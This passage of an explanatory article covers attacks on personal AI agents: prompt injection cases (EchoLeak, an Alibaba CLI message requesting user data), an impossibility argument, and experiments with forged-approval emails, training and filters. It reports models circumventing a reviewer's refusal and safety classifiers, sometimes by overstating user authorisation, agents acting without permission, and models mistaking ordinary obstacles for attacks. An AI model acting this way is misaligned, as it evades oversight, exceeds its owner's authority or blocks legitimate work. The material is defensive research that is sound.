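# Attacks on personal AI agents, and how an agent can verify its user and resist takeover

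## What a personal agent is and who may instruct it

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through tools such as email, files, a web browser or a payment card. It can send an email itself, while a chatbot only writes a draft for the user to send. Personal agents reached the general public in 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, appeared in November 2025. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI launched agents called dots three weeks later. In November, Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that Google's version, Tasks in Gemini, was free in six countries.

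An agent that pays bills needs access to the bills and the money, and anyone who can steer the agent shares that access. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would like the help but will not give Muse or dots access to email or bank details. Kovetz worries that someone could take advantage of the agents, and that the agents could go beyond their instructions on their own.

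### The parts of an agent

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At the centre of the loop is a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, does everything else. The person who installs OpenClaw chooses its model. For the two-week security study in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran some of their six OpenClaw agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus and others on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights.

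Pirch and colleagues trace the loop using a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The message arrives through the gateway, which connects the agent to channels such as WhatsApp or Discord and filters who may talk to it. The runtime then assembles a prompt from the agent's settings, relevant memories (here, where the user lives), descriptions of the available tools and the request itself. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to fetch the forecast. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which then outputs a call to write the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

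At each step, the model receives all its information about the task as one sequence of text in its context window, which has a maximum length. The sequence includes the owner's request, the settings, and whatever the tools returned from web pages or emails. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents of this type they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which content the agent processes makes it act as if its owner had asked. New messages can also join a task that is already running. In one of OpenClaw's documented queue modes, the runtime inserts them after the current tool calls finish and before it next calls the model.

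A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or runs a command. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal with tools, though it can include its own programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents. Installing one adds a stranger's text, and sometimes a stranger's code, to the agent. The model still chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts.

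Tools need credentials such as passwords, keys for paid services, and access tokens, which let a program into an account without the password and can be revoked. By default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can reach all the files, credentials and services on that machine. Shapira and colleagues avoided this by giving each agent a rented virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. The owner then grants access to services one at a time, for instance with a token that lets the agent read a calendar but not change it.

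The model retains nothing between tasks, so OpenClaw keeps memory in files. One file holds selected long-term notes, and a dated log records each day. When the conversation grows too long for the context window, the runtime prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the conversation. Pirch and colleagues single out compression as a sensitive operation because a tool's error or an attacker's planted text can then pass from the temporary conversation into lasting memory.

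Another set of text files holds the settings. In OpenClaw, `SOUL.md` describes the agent's persona and boundaries, `AGENTS.md` its operating instructions and `USER.md` its user. The runtime copies these files into the model's context, either at the start of each session (according to OpenClaw's documentation) or on every turn (according to Shapira and colleagues). The agent can edit all of them. If an owner writes "never make purchases without approval" into `SOUL.md`, the model will usually comply, but the file can't force it to. According to *core concepts*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, only approvals and tool policy, which work outside the model, enforce such a limit.

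Scheduled tasks let the agent act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and cron jobs, which run at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. In the February 2026 study, both often failed to run, and the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal on their own, even when the researchers told them to act autonomously. Those agents acted mostly in response to messages people had just sent, whereas the companies now selling agents advertise them as acting mostly without being prompted.

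### What consumer agents may do

Muse and dots have much the same parts, but they run on the company's computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its owner, and it keeps working after the owner closes the app. The owner decides which services to connect and what Muse may do in each, such as only reading email or also sending it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Passwords and card details are stored separately, so Muse can use them without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet.

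According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the owner. A permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want a prompt for every small step, because people who see too many prompts start approving them by reflex. Lower-risk tasks that the owner has already authorised therefore go ahead without a prompt.

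A dot has its own computer, the apps its owner connects and the memory ChatGPT has built up about that person. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the owner chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price drop on a television its owner bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the owner approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. The dot may therefore take many separate actions on the site after one login approval.

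Gemini can draw on its owner's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) retells an example in which it telephoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment. It can also pay through Google Pay, under a spending cap that the owner sets beforehand. Google told CBS News that its agent Gemini Spark needs permission before it spends money or sends emails. But Google's help page for the agent in its Chrome browser, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists completing a purchase without the user's permission as a possible mistake, so the protection an approval rule gives depends on the mechanism that decides when to ask.

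### Clones

A clone is a personal agent built from a person's data to talk or decide as that person would. It speaks *as* its owner, whereas Gemini was speaking for its owner when it called the dealerships and immediately disclosed that it was an AI. A clone holds its owner's knowledge and writing style, and sometimes their voice or face. The line between clones and other agents is blurry, because any agent that has answered its owner's mail for a year has stored much of the same material.

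Frida Alim, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes clones of people that companies make from photos, video and audio. A coach, for instance, can use one to advise many clients at once. Alim suggests that the company may need to verify the identity of whoever asks for a clone before making it, and should then authenticate the creator each time they want to access, modify or operate the clone.

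A clone needs extra care because an attacker who controls it gets a convincing impersonation of the owner to use on relatives and colleagues who recognise the voice, in addition to the account access that an ordinary agent would give them. The loss is hard to undo because the owner can't replace their voice as they would a stolen password. A good clone also makes it harder for the owner to prove their identity, since once software can produce their voice and turns of phrase, neither is much evidence that the owner is speaking.

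### Who may instruct it, and what an attacker wants

Shapira and colleagues define the parties by their powers. The owner sets up and administers the agent and can change or revoke its permissions. In a consumer product, the owner is the user. The provider supplies the model and influences the agent through training and built-in restrictions that the owner never sees. Everyone else who can talk to the agent or send it content is a non-owner.

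With OpenClaw, the provider may supply only the model, but Meta supplies both Muse's model and the machine that holds its owner's data. Meta has acknowledged that it could technically access that data, although company policy forbids it, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta plans a version that encrypts the machine with a key only the owner holds.

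Most non-owners are harmless, and an agent that ignored them all would be useless. A dealership needs to be able to propose a time, and a colleague needs to be able to ask for a meeting. Many non-owners never address the agent and have only written a web page or product review that it reads. Anything a non-owner could have written counts as untrusted content, even if its author is friendly. The difficulty is letting the agent use this content as information without obeying it as instructions.

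An attacker is a non-owner, or somebody who has broken into the owner's account, with one or more of three aims. The first is to change the agent's instructions so that it does something its owner did not ask for, such as sending money. The second is to take data from the mailbox, the memory files or the stored credentials. The third is to keep control after the first contact, which requires altering something that persists (a settings file, a scheduled task or the agent's memory). Planting false entries in the agent's memory is called memory poisoning. A takeover is lasting control over what an agent believes, whom it obeys or what it can do. The aims often serve one another, since a changed instruction can make the agent hand over data or rewrite its settings.

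Over two weeks, Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers interact with their agents, and some of the researchers tried to break the systems. They recorded agents following instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information, and in some cases losing partial control of their systems. The agents had few restrictions, many could run any command on their machines, and the study was designed to find failures, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

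### Identification, authentication and authorisation

A woman comes to a primary school to collect Leo and tells the secretary that she is his aunt Anna. Claiming an identity in this way is called identification. The secretary checks the claim against her identity card, which is authentication. The secretary then decides whether she may take Leo by consulting the list of people his parents allow to collect him. Deciding what a person may do is called authorisation.

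Each step can fail even when the others succeed. Anna can't collect Leo if she isn't on the list, even if she proves who she is. An impostor who knows that Anna is on the list can leave with Leo if nobody asks for the card. The secretary can't rely on a note in Leo's bag that reads "Anna may collect me today", even if it is signed, without finding out who wrote it.

A display name in a chat only identifies the sender. Shapira and colleagues write, "Displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." Agents therefore need to check senders at the gateway. OpenClaw strongly recommends that owners list the WhatsApp senders whom the agent will accept, and other agents pair with a known account during setup. Pirch and colleagues assume in their analysis that the pairing is secure, because an attacker who could impersonate an accepted contact would defeat every safeguard behind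 it. Stronger checks include passkeys, which replace passwords with private keys on the owner's device.

Authorisation can be much more specific than a list of accepted senders. An owner might let a colleague ask the agent for free calendar slots and nothing else, and might want a fresh confirmation of large payments even when the request comes from the owner's own account. Verifying the owner also doesn't verify the content the owner asks the agent to read. When an authenticated owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the emails still come from whoever sent them.

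### Hashes, encryption and digital signatures

Many technical defences rely on three cryptographic operations. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who keeps a file's hash in a safe place can check later whether the file has changed.

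Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Some systems use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, while others use a public key that anyone can encrypt with and a private key that only its holder can decrypt with. Encryption keeps a message secret but does not by itself show who wrote it.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't show who was using the device, so a thief who can use the owner's unlocked phone may be able to produce valid signatures.

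## Prompt injection and why it is hard to rule out

Prompt injection, in which content makes an agent act as if its owner had asked, was named before personal agents were common. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate the text that followed. When that text was an instruction to write something else instead, GPT-3 followed it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

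Companies were already building products that joined their own instructions to a stranger's text and sent the result to the model, the design that Goodside's examples exploited. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post about remote work. Users soon got it to post nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten the US president.

The first proposed defenses soon failed. Goodside tried warning GPT-3 in the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the injection still worked. Goodside then proposed putting the text in a strict quotation format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. Others suggested using a second model to detect injections, until Marco Buono showed that an attacker could inject the second model too. Within a week of the first examples, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*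 to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

These early cases were direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, instead of writing to the model.

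Direct injection threatens a personal agent when people other than its owner can talk to it, such as a clone that advises clients or an assistant in a group chat. Indirect injection needs much less access, because anyone who knows the owner's email address can send text to an agent that reads the inbox.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model break its provider's rules, for instance by giving weapon-making advice. The jailbreaker is usually the user, who wants the forbidden answer. A prompt injection breaks the owner's rules for somebody else's benefit. People often confuse the terms, partly because the same wording can serve both purposes. Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. The difference affects defence. A model that refuses every harmful question may still forward its owner's mailbox to a stranger, because forwarding email is an ordinary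 task that the provider's rules don't forbid.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website asks for a username and pastes it into the middle of a command that looks up the account. An attacker can type a "username" that ends the lookup and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the table of users. Nothing in the text the database receives shows that the website's programmer wrote the first part and a stranger wrote the second.

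The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, and sends the username separately to fill the gap. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a value to look up, even if it reads like a command, so programmers don't have to guess what attackers will type. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

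David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why prompt injection is hard to rule out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The model predicts each token (a short piece of text) from all the earlier ones, and the owner's request and a stranger's email are both just earlier tokens. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or scan the email for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one itself. They can make a successful attack less likely, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

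David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that they may never fully fix the model. Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do. If the owner could not tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

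The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States are similarly cautious in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). They warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, that a web search can bring an attacker's text into the prompt, and that tools can send instructions back to the model. They recommend filters and input checks, but expect these to only "partially mitigate" the common risks. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out almost any agent that reads a person's mail and pays their bills.

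### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security startup Aim Security reported a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), an attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it followed the instructions, searched the files it could access and passed sensitive data to the attacker. It also hid where the instructions had come from. The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not need to click on anything.

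Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It finalised the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published the flaw on 11 June. Researchers showed that EchoLeak made theft possible, but Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. The official vulnerability record, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and classifies it as command injection. David C warns that the usual fixes for command injection do not work against prompt injection.

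Reddy and Gujral (2025) found in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences in a row, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic flaw was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak a longer version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. These leaks need three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An ordinary personal agent has all three as soon as its owner connects an email account, because a mailbox holds private data, accepts messages from strangers, and can send messages to anyone.

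### What people have found on the open web

Researchers developed EchoLeak. To find out what other people were attempting, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases, then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection often include examples.

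Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some businesses planted text to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Other site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and at least one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several pages carried commands to delete files on the reader's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and it saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

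The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the growth may be from a small base. The archive also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and nobody can search private email this way. A search that begins with known phrases will find crude attacks but miss well-written ones. Google's evidence therefore supports the claim that people are experimenting with injection on public pages, but is little help in judging how often attackers target particular owners.

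Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also reported live examples of prompt injection in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, has published its own observations in *Fooling AI Agents*.

One of Google's categories covers instructions that some page authors had added, asking AI systems to include useful context when summarising their pages. Google counted these as benign, though they work in the same way as the malicious ones. This makes prompt injection hard to define, because the presence of an instruction isn't enough to show that something is an attack.

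### Two hard cases

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden text and doesn't tell the agent to ignore anyone. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but the same words are part of a fraud if the sender made it up.

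Whether the false version counts as prompt injection depends on what the owner asked for. If the owner only wanted a summary of the inbox and the agent pays the refund, the email has made the agent act as if its owner had asked for a payment, which is an injection. If the owner had told the agent to pay any refund that the department head approves, the agent is doing what its owner wanted but has been deceived, as a human bookkeeper might be. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this ordinary deception, because the agent is using the email as data.

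The second case began on the night before 1 December 2026. A developer's agent had spent about an hour querying Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, through the company's official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the queries then began to return a long block of English text addressed to the agent. It contained a request for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the agent's model, its current task, its operating instructions and a list of its tools. According to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the agent was told to send all this to an address on the same Alibaba domain or have further requests refused.

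The developer sent nothing and investigated where the text came from. A separate program confirmed that the server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. A certificate is a signed file that ties a server to its domain name. Alibaba then acknowledged the messages and said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures in the form of prompts. The Hacker News points out that this explanation doesn't account for why a single request could trigger the text. There is no sign that any agent complied, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any data.

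This was still an attempted injection, even though the agent could be sure who the sender was and the sender's reason may have been sincere. The developer had authorised only some queries about cloud resources. The certificate proved that the server was Alibaba's, but it couldn't authorise Alibaba to collect the developer's email address.

Yet an agent that ignored every instruction in an error message would get stuck, because these messages routinely include steps it needs to follow, such as waiting a minute, signing in again or correcting a date. It has to follow some of the server's instructions and refuse others, sometimes in the same message.

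### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this is a matter of judging context, and they describe it using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, whether it is acceptable to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the information itself. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

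Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from sharing information to taking any action, and they fit both hard cases:

| Parameter | Question for the agent | Refund email | Alibaba Cloud's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The person claiming the refund | Alibaba's server |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The person claiming the refund | Alibaba |
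| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employer's | The developer's |
| Information type | Which data or action is involved? | A payment | Login name, email address, operating instructions |
| Transmission principle | On whose authority, and on what conditions? | The department head's approval, if it is real | The developer's permission, which covered only cloud queries |

Many known attacks supply a false value for one of these. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. In the Alibaba case, the sender was genuine but the authority was missing.

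An agent that gets all five right must still judge whether the action is legitimate. A sender might truthfully give their own name, claim no approval from anyone, and write that an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. A quick reply would serve the owner well if this is true, but if the client doesn't exist, the sender has used the agent's concern for its owner to steer it.

### The impossibility argument

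From here Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An appendix gives a short proof, which rests on four premises:

1. The agent decides using only what it can observe at that moment. Some of this is verified, such as a matching entry in the expenses system. The rest consists of claims it has no way to check.
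2. There is an action, such as paying the refund, that is appropriate in one state of the world and inappropriate in another. In the first state the department head approved the refund, and in the second an attacker invented the approval.
3. The attacker can make the second state look exactly like the first, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
4. The agent's policy, however clever, gives each set of observations some probability of acting. Call it *p*.

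Since the agent observes the same things in both states, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the forged request with probability *p* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. If *p* is 90%, the agent pays 90% of forged requests and refuses 10% of genuine ones. An agent that never pays avoids the fraud but refuses every genuine request.

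A more capable model would have the same problem, and so would a person who had only the email to go on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument differs from David C's, which is that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Theirs would hold even for a model that could, because a false claim can mislead a model that treats it only as data.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. If the agent can check with a trusted service whether the department head approved the refund, it can distinguish the two states, and the theorem does not apply to them. They still expect such pairs to exist because attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while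 each method of checking covers only some of them.

### What the experiments found

To test whether existing filters notice false claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, and the other made a neutral remark, for instance that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained phrases typical of an injection.

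Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored each email for how much it resembled an attack. Their performance was measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with a false claim than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

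The classifiers were unlikely to do well. Their makers trained them to spot attempts to override a model's instructions, and these emails contained none. They also saw only the email, without the owner's request that would show whether the claim was false. The result therefore shows that an attacker can evade the classifiers without trying to override instructions, not that the classifiers fail to detect such attempts.

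The same emails then went to two agents that could send replies. One used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and the other used SecAlign, a version of that model with extra training against injection. When the owner had asked only for a summary, the agents should never have sent anything, but the Llama agent replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised the reply rate by only a few percentage points, so the main fault was that both agents replied without their owner's permission, whatever the email contained.

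SecAlign's training may also have made it worse at flagging injections. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither agent sent anything. But when the researchers asked the agents to flag suspicious emails, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

For the main attack, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the email agent and the attacker. They picked 150 scenarios in which the owner had not authorised any reply. The original emails from the dataset got the agent to reply in only one scenario (0.67%). The attacker could then adapt, because it saw the agent's standing instructions and received advice after each failure on what to change. It had three separate runs per scenario, each of up to 15 emails, and one unauthorised reply in any run counted as a success. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email was enough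 in 61.4% of cases.

Most often, the agent had mistaken something the sender made up for the owner's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers told the attacker to use only persuasion and invent no approvals, it rarely succeeded against Claude. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, although some of those emails invented an approval anyway.

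The 96.7% figure comes from a determined attacker with a lot of help, facing an agent in an unusually weak position. The agent's instructions were to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the owner first. It had no way to check where a quoted message came from, though a real email agent could look for the message in the owner's sent folder. Still, someone who had tested the agent only on the fixed set of emails, where the figure was 0.67%, would have thought it almost immune.

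Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, the owner let a colleague make one kind of request, and the colleague later made another kind. The agents carried out this request less often after a history of ordinary requests than when it was the colleague's first message. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2% to 24.5% with GPT-5.4. The history evidently helped the agents work out what the owner had meant, but it would also help an attacker patient enough to shape it.

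In the second, an email from a colleague openly asked the agent both to do a task the owner had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and to send an outside contact a message the owner had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude in 6%. When the owner added an instruction that external messages needed their approval, Claude and GPT-5.4 stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

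### How far the argument reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe their argument as informal, but the appendix derives the trade-off from their premises in a few lines. The claim that real agents will often face states they can't tell apart remains informal. The theorem also assumes that someone has already decided which actions are appropriate, but owners often give permission in vague terms.

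A stronger objection is that many important claims can be checked. The agent can look up the approval in the expenses system, require a digital signature from the department head, or ask its owner. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept all three, but reply that no set of checks will cover every story an attacker might tell. However, the agent only needs good evidence before a fairly short list of actions, such as paying money, sharing private files or changing its own settings. It can refuse to take those actions on a claim it can't verify, however convincing the email is. Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do rely on the same idea.

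The drawback is that the agent will sometimes refuse or delay a genuine request, but this is often acceptable. The theorem counts the two errors equally, but owners don't. If a real refund waits a day for the department head to confirm it, the claimant is annoyed, but if the agent pays a forged one, the money may be gone. The theorem allows an owner to choose an agent that often refuses or delays genuine requests so that it almost never acts on forged ones.

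If an agent checked with its owner before each small step, it would use up the time it was meant to save, and Meta's executives already worry that people approve prompts by reflex when they see too many. For low-stakes actions, such as confirming a meeting, most owners will probably prefer an agent that acts on what it reads without asking, even if it is sometimes wrong.

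## Training and filters against injection, and how often attacks still succeed

To defend the model itself, companies that sell agents train it to disregard instructions from the wrong source and add filters that inspect what it reads and what it is about to do. David C expected such methods to make attacks rarer without ruling them out, and the companies now publish figures on how much rarer these methods make them.

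### Training a model to rank its instructions

Instruction ranking orders the sources of text in an agent's context by priority, with the company's rules first, the owner's request second and text returned by tools last. Developers write training examples in which these sources conflict, such as a request to summarise a web page that contains an order to visit another site, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked source. After this training, the model should report the instructions in an email without following them.

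OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this ranking the "instruction hierarchy". GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer. It resisted 99.79% of attacks in outside content, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6, with few direct attacks succeeding but more succeeding through tools and outside content.

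Ranking instructions by source depends on the model correctly identifying where each passage came from, and a stranger can imitate the marks that show where an email begins and ends. Owners also make the ranking less clear. An owner who tells an agent to "deal with whatever the school sends" gives the school's emails some of their own authority, and the model has to infer how much.

### Training on attacks

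In adversarial training, developers find attacks that work on a model, train it to resist them, and repeat. Attacking a system to find its weak points is called red-teaming. People do it slowly, so OpenAI trained a model to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how that model learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra, while also training it to keep completing legitimate tasks. Without those tasks, a model could score perfectly by ignoring every email that contains a request.

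The 99.79% figure comes from GPT-Red's own tests, and a model is likely to do best against the attacker it practised on. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker kept out of training. OpenAI reports no such split for injection, so an outsider's test is a better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Training against attacks can also have side effects, as SecAlign's failure to flag many injections suggested. OpenAI found that its models sometimes made the opposite mistake, treating ordinary obstacles in a test as prompt injections, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A personal agent that made this mistake might ignore a genuine notice from its owner's bank.

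### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter works alongside the model and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It is usually a classifier, a program that scores each piece of text and flags any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless emails.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes filters on both input and output. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A probe is usually a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because an input filter looks for signs of an attack, it can miss an ordinary-looking email that falsely claims permission, as Meta's Prompt Guard did.

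A second classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It doesn't have to recognise the attack, because an action such as sending a whole mailbox to an unknown address looks dangerous whatever led the agent to try it. But it can miss harmful actions that look harmless, such as marking an email as read when it contains a deadline.

Anthropic combines the probes and the tool-call classifier in a setting called auto mode, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each filter missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would pass both. But the misses may well be related. A fake invoice from a plausible supplier could pass the probes because it resembles ordinary business, and the payment could pass the classifier for the same reason.

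Filters also fail if the agent works around them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they run, and OpenAI tested what its models did after a refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the poorly configured reviewer. Astra did neither in the same tests. Anthropic found rare cases of Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. No attacker was involved in those cases, and the model was trying to finish its task.

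### What 272,000 attempts found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

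In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer had hidden this from the user. An attack generally had to pass both checks to succeed.

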